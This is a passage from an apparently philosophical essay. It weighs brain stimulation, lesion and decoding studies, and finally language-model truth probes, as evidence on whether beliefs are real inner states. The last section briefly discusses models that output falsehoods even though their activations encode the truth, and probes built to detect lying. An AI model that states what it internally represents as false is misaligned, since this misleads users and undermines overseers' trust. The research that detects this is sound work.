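The researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those it shifted choices towards the site's preferred direction. The monkeys gained nothing by following the current because, as Cicmil and Krug (2015) explain in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, the drink depended on the real motion of the dots whether or not the current was on. The current is also unlikely to have simply pushed the monkeys' eyes towards one of the lights, because the positions of the lights varied widely from site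 to site. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

This result is good evidence that the monkey uses the information in V5, and so that V5 represents motion in the strictest sense. Decoding alone could not have provided this evidence.

Stimulation can also suggest that the brain does not use some information for a particular task. Many V5 cells respond to depth as well as motion, and some distinguish small differences in depth well enough to account for a monkey's performance on a fine depth task. Cicmil and Krug report that when Uka and DeAngelis stimulated sites with such cells, the monkeys' judgements of large depth differences shifted but their fine judgements did not. Uka and DeAngelis suggest that most V5 cells signal depth relative to the point the animal is looking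 at, whereas the fine task required comparing a patch with its immediate surroundings. A negative result like this is weaker evidence than a positive one, since the current might have failed to shift the judgements for other reasons.

A monkey's judgement that the dots are moving up is close to a simple perceptual belief. But the current probably changed the evidence for the judgement rather than the judgement itself. Newsome and colleagues leave open how and where the brain turns such signals into a decision.

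### Intentions and false beliefs produced by a current

Unlike monkeys, human patients can describe what stimulation does to them. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven people who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although electrodes on their muscles detected no muscle activity.

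Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes a patient who wanted to lick his lips. After more stimulation, he said he had moved his mouth and talked, and asked what he had said. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. One patient bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. Yong contrasts these results with a 1991 experiment in which Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary actions.

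| Area stimulated | What patients reported | What their bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, weaker current | A wish to move that felt like their own | No movement |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | Having moved | No movement |
| Premotor cortex | Not having moved | Movement |
| Supplementary motor area (Fried) | An irrepressible urge that seemed to go beyond their own will | Movement, with enough current |

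These experiments avoid the problem of choice history because the surgeon decided when the intention would occur. The results also show that people's beliefs about their own movements can depend on brain activity rather than on whether they moved.

It is less clear that the parietal current produced an intention. An intention normally leads to action unless something prevents it, and these patients felt they wanted to move but did not move. Fried's patients had urges that could lead to movement but did not feel like their own decisions. So each experiment seems to have produced part of what we ordinarily mean by an intention.

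The belief about having talked does better on Dennett's test for inserted beliefs than Tom's belief about having a brother in Cleveland. The patient who asked what he had said drew a sensible conclusion from his false belief, that there must have been some words. But this is one remark from one person. A better test would be to tell patients that their muscles had not moved and see whether they changed their minds.

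Even if the belief was real, the current may not have caused it directly. It may have produced a vivid sensation of moving, which the patient then believed in the usual way, just as someone who sees a flash believes there was a light. The contents were also limited to a body part and a simple action, and the surgeon could choose them only by moving the electrode. Nobody has used a current to give a person a belief like the one about milk in the fridge, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether such beliefs are separate states with parts that recur in other beliefs, as Fodor's theory requires.

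The patients also had brain tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one patient's tumour was close to the stimulated site and might have caused the surrounding cortex to reorganise. In that paper's own experiment, magnetic pulses sent through the skull to the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. But the researchers mostly targeted a different part of the parietal cortex, used half-second bursts instead of four-second ones, and asked about sensations rather than intentions, so their result does not refute the earlier one.

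### Why human stimulation is rare and coarse

Opening a healthy volunteer's skull for an experiment would be unethical, so researchers depend on people who need surgery for epilepsy or a tumour, or who volunteer to test implants for blindness. The illness determines which brain areas researchers can reach, and they have little time to run the hundreds of controlled trials that the monkeys completed.

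Surgeons also usually place electrodes on the surface of the brain, where they need 10 to 100 times as much current to make someone see a spot of light as a fine electrode inside the tissue does. According to Cicmil and Krug, surface electrodes on the human visual cortex typically need between 1,000 and 5,000 microamps. In the monkeys' V5, raising the current from 10 to 80 microamps removed the bias towards one direction and made performance worse overall, probably because the current reached cells with other preferences.

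The results of stimulation vary for complex contents such as faces. In one study, stimulation at two thirds of the sites that responded to faces either made patients hallucinate something related to faces or briefly stopped them from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulation through an electrode over the fusiform face area produced a simple spot of light or nothing.

### Writing patterns of activity with light

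In animals, researchers can be much more precise about which cells they activate. In optogenetics, they give neurons a light-sensitive protein, originally from algae, so that they can control the neurons' activity with light. The technique's inventors, Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel, won a Nobel Prize for it in October 2026, as The Transmitter's *Nobel Prize-winning optogenetics revolutionized neuroscience* (2026) reports.

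Lucas (2026), in *2026 Nobel Prize in Medicine Honors Breakthrough*, mentions an experiment in which scientists used light to reactivate a fear memory in mice. This comes closer to reactivating a stored belief than anything in the human experiments, because the mice had acquired the memory earlier. But a frightened mouse may be remembering a particular event or may simply be afraid. To tell which, an experimenter would have to reactivate two memories that are equally frightening but call for different behaviour.

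Newer microscopes can shape light to fall on individually selected cells. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) used this method to study illusory contours, which are edges that an animal sees where the picture contains only fragments of a shape. The researchers recorded several thousand neurons in V1 while mice looked at such pictures, and identified the cells that responded to the illusory edge. When they activated those cells with light, the cells helped fill in the rest of the activity pattern within V1, so they do more than reflect an inference made elsewhere in the brain.

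The most recent comparable work is by Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*. They grouped neurons in mouse V1 by the edge angle each responded to most strongly, activated one group at a time with light, and recorded the resulting activity. From those recordings, a decoder trained only on responses to real images could identify the activated group's angle.

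Decoding a pattern from the cells that light has just activated shows little more than that the light hit its targets. In a more informative second experiment, Abdeladim and colleagues activated groups of 3 to 20 cells in a different visual area and trained a decoder to tell two such patterns apart. The decoder was right 88% of the time using every recorded cell, 73% without the targeted cells, and 65% using only cells in other visual areas, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about which cells were activated had therefore spread to other parts of the cortex. The researchers did not test whether the two patterns made the mice see or do anything different.

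Other researchers use a decoder to choose which cells to stimulate. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, researchers trained a decoder to predict from a mouse's brain activity whether the mouse would push or pull, then selected the neurons with the largest weights to stimulate with light. Haufe and colleagues showed that a cell with a large weight may carry no signal, but the researchers reduced this risk by checking the selected neurons' activity before stimulating them.

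### When silencing an area disrupts another one

Silencing part of a brain is a less simple test of what that part does than it seems. An animal may lose an ability when the part is inactive even if that part isn't responsible for the ability, as Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) show in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*.

A zebra finch sings a learned song whose timing probably comes from a brain area called HVC, which receives signals from another area, Nif. When researchers injected Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, their songs became unstructured, like those of young birds just starting to learn. But after the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were close to normal when they started singing again two days later. They had not practised in the meantime, so they cannot have relearned the song using other parts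 of the brain. The effect of muscimol is therefore not good evidence that Nif stores or produces part of the song.

To find out what had happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and the pattern of activity in HVC also recovered. Nif probably supplies background input that keeps HVC neurons close to firing, so when the input disappears, HVC stops working properly until its neurons adjust their own sensitivity. In a computer model of HVC, this kind of adjustment was enough to restore the song.

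The same discrepancy appeared in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex ruined their timing, but rats could still perform the task after researchers permanently removed the area. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same two results.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite way, by making an area look unimportant. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal soon recovers from losing one of them but has a lasting deficit if it loses both. Someone who destroyed only one might wrongly conclude that it plays no part in eye movements. The monkeys in the motion experiments also recovered within a week of small lesions in V5, though a monkey that lost all of V5 on one side never fully recovered. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*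 (Reardon, 2015), Deisseroth responds to the songbird study by saying that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the songbirds to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Silencing Nif disrupts the song, so Nif is relevant to singing, but we cannot tell from this what Nif contributes. They make the same point about removing components from artificial networks. They advise saying in advance what operation a component performs, and then predicting what should change when it is disturbed and what should stay the same.

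The V5 lesions are a good example of this. After one lesion, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its visual field. It could still judge motion on the other side, and the angle of faint stripes on the affected side, as well as before. If the lesion had simply made the monkey less attentive or less able to see, it should have done worse on at least one of these other tasks.

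### The transistors that stopped *Donkey Kong*

Many neuroscientists think their main problem is a shortage of data. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. A simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors and runs real games, and an experimenter can change anything in it.

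Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were needed for only one game. The usual reasoning of lesion studies would suggest that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is specialised for that game.

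But no transistor in the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Each one belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, which adds binary digits. One game may fail without a certain transistor because it is the only one of the three that needs a particular operation to start, and a fourth game might need that operation too. The lesion results are accurate, but "needed for *Donkey Kong*" reflects which games the experimenter chose and doesn't describe what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but it is very hard to find a task that makes a brain do only one thing.

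The comparison with brains is limited because a single missing transistor can stop the chip from working at all, whereas most brains tolerate the loss of individual cells and can reorganise after damage. The lesion analysis was also cruder than the best experiments on animals. Salzman and colleagues predicted which way the monkey's choices would shift from what the V5 cells responded to, but researchers can't make a similar prediction about a transistor from a list of the games that fail to start without it.

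Someone looking for beliefs could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that removing a component stops a person or a network from saying that there is milk in the fridge, but doesn't affect two other statements. The component might be needed for every statement about food, or for every sentence containing "in", so an experimenter who tested only these three statements would not have shown that it is the belief about the milk.

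## Why the brain evidence did not settle whether beliefs exist

Neuroscientists can now recover the gist of a story from a brain scan, tell with well above chance accuracy whether a person has just accepted a statement, and shift a monkey's judgement by applying a small electric current to its brain. These findings are compatible with the view that beliefs are real inner states, the view that they are patterns in behaviour, and the view that there are no beliefs.

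De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, traces the dispute between realists and eliminativists about beliefs to a single argument: folk psychology is a successful theory, successful theories are true, and so the beliefs it mentions exist. Fodor, a realist, accepts the argument. Churchland, an eliminativist, agrees that success is the test but thinks folk psychology fails it. De Brigard rejects their shared assumption that a theory's success or failure settles whether the things it mentions exist. He also argues, against Churchland, that folk psychology was always meant to explain what people do, not what happens inside them. For example, if a friend agrees to meet you at three, you can predict where she will be then, whatever neuroscientists find in her brain.

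### Decoded contents as signs of inner states

A realist can combine several experiments into a good case. Fodor's theory requires the same content to occur under different attitudes. Horikawa's decoder, trained on brain activity from people watching videos, could identify videos that they recalled, so seeing and remembering seem to share some of the same activity. Harris and colleagues found that brain activity differed between accepting and rejecting a statement in a similar way for mathematical and ethical statements, which suggests that the attitude is partly separate from the content. Mitchell and colleagues' model predicted scans for nouns that were not in its training data, so the code is more than a list. The realist's simplest explanation is that brains contain states with contents, and that a person can take different attitudes to the same content.

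Evidence supports a view only if it would have been less likely had the view been false. A linear decoder could have separated the true sentences from the false ones in Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues built to illustrate a memory without beliefs. Eliminativists therefore expect decoders to work too. Failed decoding would also have done little to undermine realism. Dewhurst (2021) points out in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* that Fodor held psychology to be independent of neuroscience in a way that protects it from refutation by brain data. If failing to find belief-like states in scans would not have counted against realism, finding some cannot count for much in its favour.

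### A decoder can return only the labels in its training set

An alchemist could sort samples by whether they shine, label the shiny ones "ensouled by mercury", and train a classifier to predict the label from how much light each sample reflects at different wavelengths. The classifier would do very well on new samples because shiny things reflect light in similar ways, but its accuracy would not show that a spirit inhabits any of them.

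An eliminativist can say the same about Douglas and colleagues' classifiers of belief. The researchers supplied the only two labels the classifiers could return, "believe" and "disbelieve". These categories must correlate with differences in brain activity, because classifiers trained on arbitrary labels would have performed at chance on new trials. It doesn't follow that they are the best categories for describing that activity, or that they match the way the brain is organised.

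A decoder could predict which statements people accept even if the brain had no state of belief. Suppose the brain registers how familiar a statement is. Half the statements are familiar, and people accept 80% of the familiar ones and reject 80% of the unfamiliar ones, for various reasons. A decoder that detects familiarity perfectly, and nothing else, would correctly predict whether people accept a statement 80% of the time.

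Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, think it would not help to take the labels from the participant's brain instead of from the researcher. Even if Fodor is right that people think in an inner language, and researchers could isolate its words, someone would still have to translate them into English. Several translations might be equally defensible, and the researcher's own label is likely to be as good as any. This is a fair answer to a complaint about wording, but a better translation would not address the eliminativist's complaint that the labels may refer to nothing real.

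The labelling argument has a weakness too, because it applies to every vocabulary. Even a decoder trained on the categories of a perfect future neuroscience would return only those categories. The argument therefore removes support that decoding seemed to give folk psychology, but it provides no evidence that folk psychology is false. To get that evidence, an eliminativist has to compare folk psychology's categories with a rival set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue more generally that a single decoding model's success does little to constrain theory, and that researchers have to test many models against one another.

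Categories derived from a set of brain scans will nearly always describe those scans better than categories people already had, because they were fitted to that data. A fair comparison would therefore test both kinds of category on new people and new tasks, and on how well they predict behaviour as well as brain activity. In the made-up case, "familiar" describes brain activity better than "believed" does, but predicting whether someone will bet money on a familiar statement they reject requires knowing what they believe. To support the eliminativist's conclusion, the new categories would have to do better on both measures, and they could easily do better on brain activity but worse on behaviour.

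Some results would count against the eliminativist. Suppose an algorithm grouped unlabeled brain scans by similarity, and its two main groups corresponded to accepted and rejected statements, across topics and people. The eliminativist would then find it hard to argue that the researchers had only recovered their own labels.

### Whether psychological categories match the brain

Neuroscientists have their own version of this debate. Dewhurst traces it to a 2005 paper by Price and Friston, who introduced the term "cognitive ontology" for the set of mental functions that imaging studies assume. They wanted a one-to-one match between functions and brain structures, but gave an example where this fails. An area on the underside of the left half of the brain is active when people read words, classify animals, and process things they see or touch. Price and Friston proposed a single, more general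 function for it, "sensorimotor integration". Critics replied that a label that broad explains nothing.

Other researchers have revised the categories to fit the data. Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) compared published imaging results for five functions: working memory, response selection, response inhibition, task switching and cognitive control. Response selection had a distinct pattern. The results did not distinguish working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control from one another, and were unclear for task switching, so they supported two or three categories rather than five. Anderson stopped assigning one function to each brain area and proposed describing each area by a profile of how much it contributes to many kinds of task. Dewhurst observes that such profiles look nothing like the categories of folk psychology.

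Russell Poldrack, who started an online database of mental functions and the tasks that measure them, said in an interview on Brain Inspired's *BI 092 Russ Poldrack* that many of our ways of dividing up the mind are "almost certainly wrong", meaning that they don't reflect how the brain organises its computations. But his own decoding results show that the existing categories still have some use. *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function* (Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson, 2009) reports a classifier that learned from some people's scans and identified the mental states of others with 80% accuracy, where chance was 13%.

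A mismatch can also come from the tasks rather than the categories. According to *How to build a cognitive ontology*, neuroscientists have no standard task for working memory. Some ask people to watch for a pattern in a series of digits, while others ask them to repeat digits back or match an item to one shown earlier. If brain scans differ across these tasks, working memory may be a bad category, or the tasks may involve different mixtures of other abilities. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) consider it a fundamental challenge to isolate a mental function with a task, and a deeper one to link functions selectively to brain systems.

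The case against one-to-one matching is strong, but it supports eliminativism less than eliminativists might hope. Response inhibition and task switching are terms from the psychology laboratory, so merging them does not change the concepts of belief and desire. One-to-one matching is also too strict a test, because a circuit can have a definite function and still be used for many purposes. Many different games can use the circuits that add binary digits in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, and addition is still a correct description of what those circuits do.

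In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) argues more generally that the fundamental problem is how we could know that the background scheme of our psychological theories is correct, and that current attempts to solve it are unlikely to succeed. He thinks this pushes us towards instrumentalism, which treats mental categories as useful tools and leaves open whether they describe anything real. An instrumentalist can go on using "belief" in a decoding study, but still has to explain why the tool works so well.

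### Decoding as another way to detect a pattern

Interpretationists can explain what these decoders detect, since they think the pattern in behaviour is real. They can point out that every decoder of belief or intention relied on behaviour to establish what the person believed or intended. Haynes and colleagues knew whether a person had intended to add because the person then gave the sum. Douglas and colleagues knew what people believed from the keys they pressed. On this view, a decoder is an indirect way of detecting what anyone could have found out by asking or watching.

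Dewhurst argues that to say someone believes something is to say that they are likely to act as though it were true, without claiming anything about the mechanisms involved. Realists and eliminativists both take folk psychology to be a literal description of the inside of the head, so they treat each mismatch with the brain as a threat to it. If folk psychology instead describes whole persons, neuroscientists can revise their categories freely, and people can still use folk psychology to predict what others will do. Dewhurst compares the tendencies we attribute to people with the solubility of sugar, which is real even though you can't learn anything about molecules from it.

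This view explains well why so many brain results left the debate where it was. But it also implies, as Dewhurst accepts, that no discovery about the brain could show that people lack beliefs as long as they go on behaving in the right ways. Many people will think this makes it too easy to count as having beliefs. Chemists explained why sugar dissolves as well as saying that it is soluble, and it is reasonable to ask what in the brain makes someone act as though there is milk in the fridge. The view also has trouble with Sam, the art critic, who will act as though his son's paintings are good whether he is loyal or deluded. Anyone who feels sure that he is one or the other will want a theory of belief to do more than summarize what Sam would do.

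### What counts as reading a mind

One way to try to avoid the dispute is to ask only whether scientists can read minds. Rathkopf and colleagues set four conditions for mind reading. The researchers must discern mental content. They must do so by predicting some property of the experimental condition, such as which picture was on the screen. The participant must not deliberately produce words or other conventional signs during the test. The algorithm that makes the prediction must receive only neural data. The third condition excludes a paralysed patient who answers "yes" by counting backwards to raise the activity in a language area, because that patient is sending a message, much as if they had nodded.

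Haxby and colleagues already met these conditions for mind reading in 2001, when they used brain activity to tell whether people were looking at houses or faces. Rathkopf and colleagues accept this and argue that no sharp line separates such simple cases from more impressive ones. They propose grading experiments on several scales instead, but leave out accuracy because some experiments have already reached its ceiling.

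One scale is granularity, or how many alternatives the decoder chooses between. A thought can always be more specific than those alternatives. For example, a decoder may tell chairs from tables while the participant is thinking that this is a Barcelona chair, designed by Mies van der Rohe in 1929. Another scale is how far the test differs from the training. In one study, a decoder trained on blind people identified the kinds of sound that sighted people were hearing, though it had only four kinds to choose from.

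Experiments also score higher if the decoded content depends less on what the experimenter presents. Rissman and colleagues had people wear cameras around their necks for three weeks, then scanned them while they looked at photographs from their own cameras and from other people's. A decoder could tell almost perfectly which photographs came from the participant's own life. On the last scale, experiments score higher if the decoder relies less on background knowledge. Huth and colleagues' decoder of film scenes chose among 1,705 labels with the help of a dictionary database, which stopped it from rating "station wagon" as more probable than "car". Story decoders that rely on a language model to propose the next words would also score lower on this scale.

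The camera experiment comes closest to the subject of belief. The same photograph can be a memory for one person and new to another, so the decoder must have detected something about the person's relation to the picture, not just its content. Apart from that experiment, these scales measure how well a decoder recovers content. Rathkopf and colleagues say that researchers could learn what someone is thinking without learning much about how the brain works. A decoder could therefore score highest on all four scales while realists, eliminativists and interpretationists still disagreed about what it had read.

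### What decoders leave unexplained

Weiskopf (2021), in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, separates two inferences that researchers often confuse. In a predictive inference, brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, as a blood test can be a reliable sign of diabetes. In a functional inference, the activity is a sign of the process because its function is to carry out that process. Decoders are well suited to prediction, but researchers tend to state their conclusions in functional terms. In 2013, for example, Soon and colleagues predicted with 59% accuracy whether people would add or subtract, four seconds before those people were aware of deciding, and concluded that the brain areas they had decoded encode intentions.

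Weiskopf illustrates the problem with an experiment by Knops and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in part of the parietal cortex, with about 70% accuracy. They then applied it, unchanged, to scans of the same people doing arithmetic. With "right" standing for addition and "left" for subtraction, it was correct about 55% of the time (61% for addition and 49% for subtraction). Even if that small effect is real, the classifier cannot show whether the area is concerned with eye movements, arithmetic, or something more abstract that both involve.

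Classifiers are also not designed to find causes. Weiskopf mentions companies that predict which customers are about to leave. The customers who would respond to a special offer overlap by only about half with those the company expects to lose, so a classifier can predict an outcome well without showing what to change to affect it.

*Mental state decoders* (2024) goes much further. It argues that fMRI decoders cannot separate the mechanisms of a mental state from its by-products, so we learn nothing useful about neurophysiology from them. It also argues that decoders can probably never guide real-world decisions, and that the time and money would be better spent on other research.

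Studies of pain provide some of the best evidence for this pessimism. *The Hard Limits of Decoding Mental States* (Jabakhanji, Vigotsky and colleagues, 2020) compared three published pain decoders whose weights were only weakly correlated (0.16 to 0.30). On data from 113 people, all three performed about equally well, scoring a random scan of someone in pain higher than a random comparison scan about 73% of the time. A random tenth of each decoder's voxels was enough to match its full performance. The pattern of weights in a successful decoder may therefore reveal very little about how the brain produces pain.

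Jabakhanji and colleagues also found that decoders which could tell two states apart were poor at identifying one state by itself. They compare the two tasks to picking out the pug when a pug and a French bulldog stand side by side, and deciding whether a single dog is a pug. Douglas and colleagues tested only the easier task, because they trained their classifiers to distinguish belief from disbelief and not from every other mental state.

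Builders of decoders have a reply, though they made it to a different critique, one about measuring pain. Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues, in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, insist that a patient's own report will always be the gold standard. Woo, in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age* (2026), agrees that no brain measure can prove or disprove someone's pain, but cites the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong and some are useful. For example, a brain measure might help a drug trial separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it to work. Woo adds that failures are informative too, since models that predict one patient's chronic pain do not work for another, which shows how personal pain is. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*,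 likewise found that brain signals track changes in one person's pain better than differences between people.

Woo argues convincingly that decoders are useful, but a useful decoder of pain or belief need not reveal what pain or belief is. Weiskopf takes a middle position, treating decoding as an early step in a longer investigation. If many different models point to the same brain area, and activity there also predicts behaviour, researchers have a good place to look for mechanisms. This view seems fairer than dismissing decoders, since researchers have already used a decoder of pushing and pulling to choose which neurons to stimulate in mice.

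### Tests that would divide the positions

None of the experimenters who decoded judgements or intentions tested the claims on which realists and eliminativists disagree most. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, so that someone can forget where their car keys are and forget nothing else. An experimenter could test this by teaching someone twenty new facts, later convincing them that one is wrong, and checking whether only the activity associated with that fact changes. Harris and colleagues averaged over hundreds of statements, and Douglas and colleagues pooled all their topics. Their methods could detect acceptance in general, but could not distinguish the twenty facts from one another.

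People also ordinarily assume that a single belief can cause an action independently of the person's other beliefs. If someone could suppress only Inspector Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed, he should still conclude that the butler is lying, because he believes that the train is out of service. But he might now try to book a room. Nobody can suppress a single belief this way with an electrode. Surgeons have produced beliefs and urges with electrical current, but these concerned simple movements, and the surgeons could not choose which other beliefs to leave unchanged.

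Finally, a belief should be the same state in different tasks. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will say so when asked, leave milk off the shopping list and offer a guest white coffee. An experimenter could train a decoder while people answer questions about what is in the fridge, then test it while they write shopping lists and nobody mentions milk. Horikawa's transfer from watching to recalling comes closest to this, but it involved the content of a video, not a belief that guides action. Success would weaken the labelling argument, because the decoder would be predicting behaviour for which it had no labels. Failure would be a problem for a realist who expects one inner state to produce all three actions. It would not be a problem for Dewhurst, who would still say that the person has the belief because they say there is milk, don't buy any and offer it to the guest.

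## Probing language models for what they take to be true

Asking a language model is the simplest way to find out what it takes to be true, but its answers can be misleading. Models learn to continue text the way people write it, including common misconceptions, and companies then train them further to give answers that users rate highly. A model can therefore output a falsehood even when its activations contain enough information to identify it as false. Since 2022, researchers have looked for that information with probes, which are decoders trained on a network's activations.

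A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network processes each vector separately. So when the model processes "The earth is round", the vector for "The" cannot contain anything about "round", but the vector for the last token may contain a judgement about the whole statement. Most probes therefore receive the last token's vector from one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

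The brain decoders for nouns, stories and videos identified content without showing whether the person believed it. A truth probe labels activations from statements on any topic "true" or "false" without identifying what the statements say, much as Douglas and colleagues' classifiers returned "believe" or "disbelieve". Even a perfect truth probe would find at most something common to all the statements a model accepts, not a separate state for each belief.

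### Learning from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described one of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Tom Mitchell was also the first author of the study that predicted brain scans for new nouns. The probe's training data were 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. About half were true, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion", and the rest were false, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom".

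According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell fed these statements to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and recorded activations at five of each model's 32 layers. Their probe was a small network with three hidden layers, so it could learn curved boundaries as well as flat ones. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They report an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, where guessing would be right about half the time. The probe was also more reliable than the probability the model assigned to each sentence, which depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are as well as whether it is true.

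Testing on a new topic is stricter than Douglas and colleagues' test, which pooled all their topics. But Azaria and Mitchell labeled statements by whether they were true, while Douglas and colleagues used each participant's own judgment. If a model has absorbed a misconception, training the probe on correct labels pushes it to disagree with the model.

### Learning from consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that answers "Yes", x⁺, and one that answers "No", x⁻. A linear probe turned the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), meant as the probability that the answer is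 true. Training then adjusted the probe to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could satisfy it by returning 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this, because it is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that returns 0.5 for both texts has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. One that returns 0.9 for both has a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. One that returns 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

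A probe could get a low loss just by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No". The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so they scored each probe under whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. No probe could therefore score below 50%.

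Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including questions about common sense, the topics of news stories and whether a review was favourable. One model had been trained on most of these sets, so they left it out of the averages. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA began to imitate the errors, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model was 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them, so the activations still contained the information needed for the correct answers.

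The probe was least accurate on GPT-J, where it was right 61.7% of the time. GPT-J was the only one of the six models with the design that chatbots use.

### The difference between two averages

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions with an even simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over true statements, averaged them over false ones, and subtracted:

w = (mean for true statements) − (mean for false statements)

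If two units average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the truth direction is (2, −1).

Using the difference of means avoids the problem Haufe and colleagues described, in which units that carry no signal get large weights. In the earlier example with A = y + 3n and B = n, the average of B is zero for both labels, so the difference of means points along A alone, the unit that carries the label. The probe is less accurate, however, because it no longer uses B to subtract the noise from A.

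Poulis, Crovella and Terzi write in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that Marks and Tegmark's truth directions worked across topics and sentence structures, but that Marks and Tegmark looked only at particular layers and factual statements.

### Statements containing "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They then negated some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the new statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracies for the rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell probe across three of the model's last layers.

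| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that is right only 37% of the time would be right 63% of the time if its answers were reversed, so it has detected something. It may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, and adding "not" doesn't change that.

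The unsupervised probes did no better. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on simple sentences and their negations, the loss fell almost to zero but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probes' output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. They had learned to detect the word "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues did. This shows that a probe can be consistent without detecting truth, but it does not refute the results of Burns and colleagues, who used longer texts with a fixed structure.

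Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data would not fully solve the problem. A labelled training set can contain only statements whose truth nobody disputes, so nearly all the true ones will also be widely believed and easy to check online. A probe might have learned any of these properties, and they diverge on the questions people would most like to use a probe for, such as whether raising the minimum wage increases unemployment. Checking that a probe's outputs for a statement and its negation are consistent would not distinguish the properties either. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so a probe that detected popular opinion would also have a low loss.

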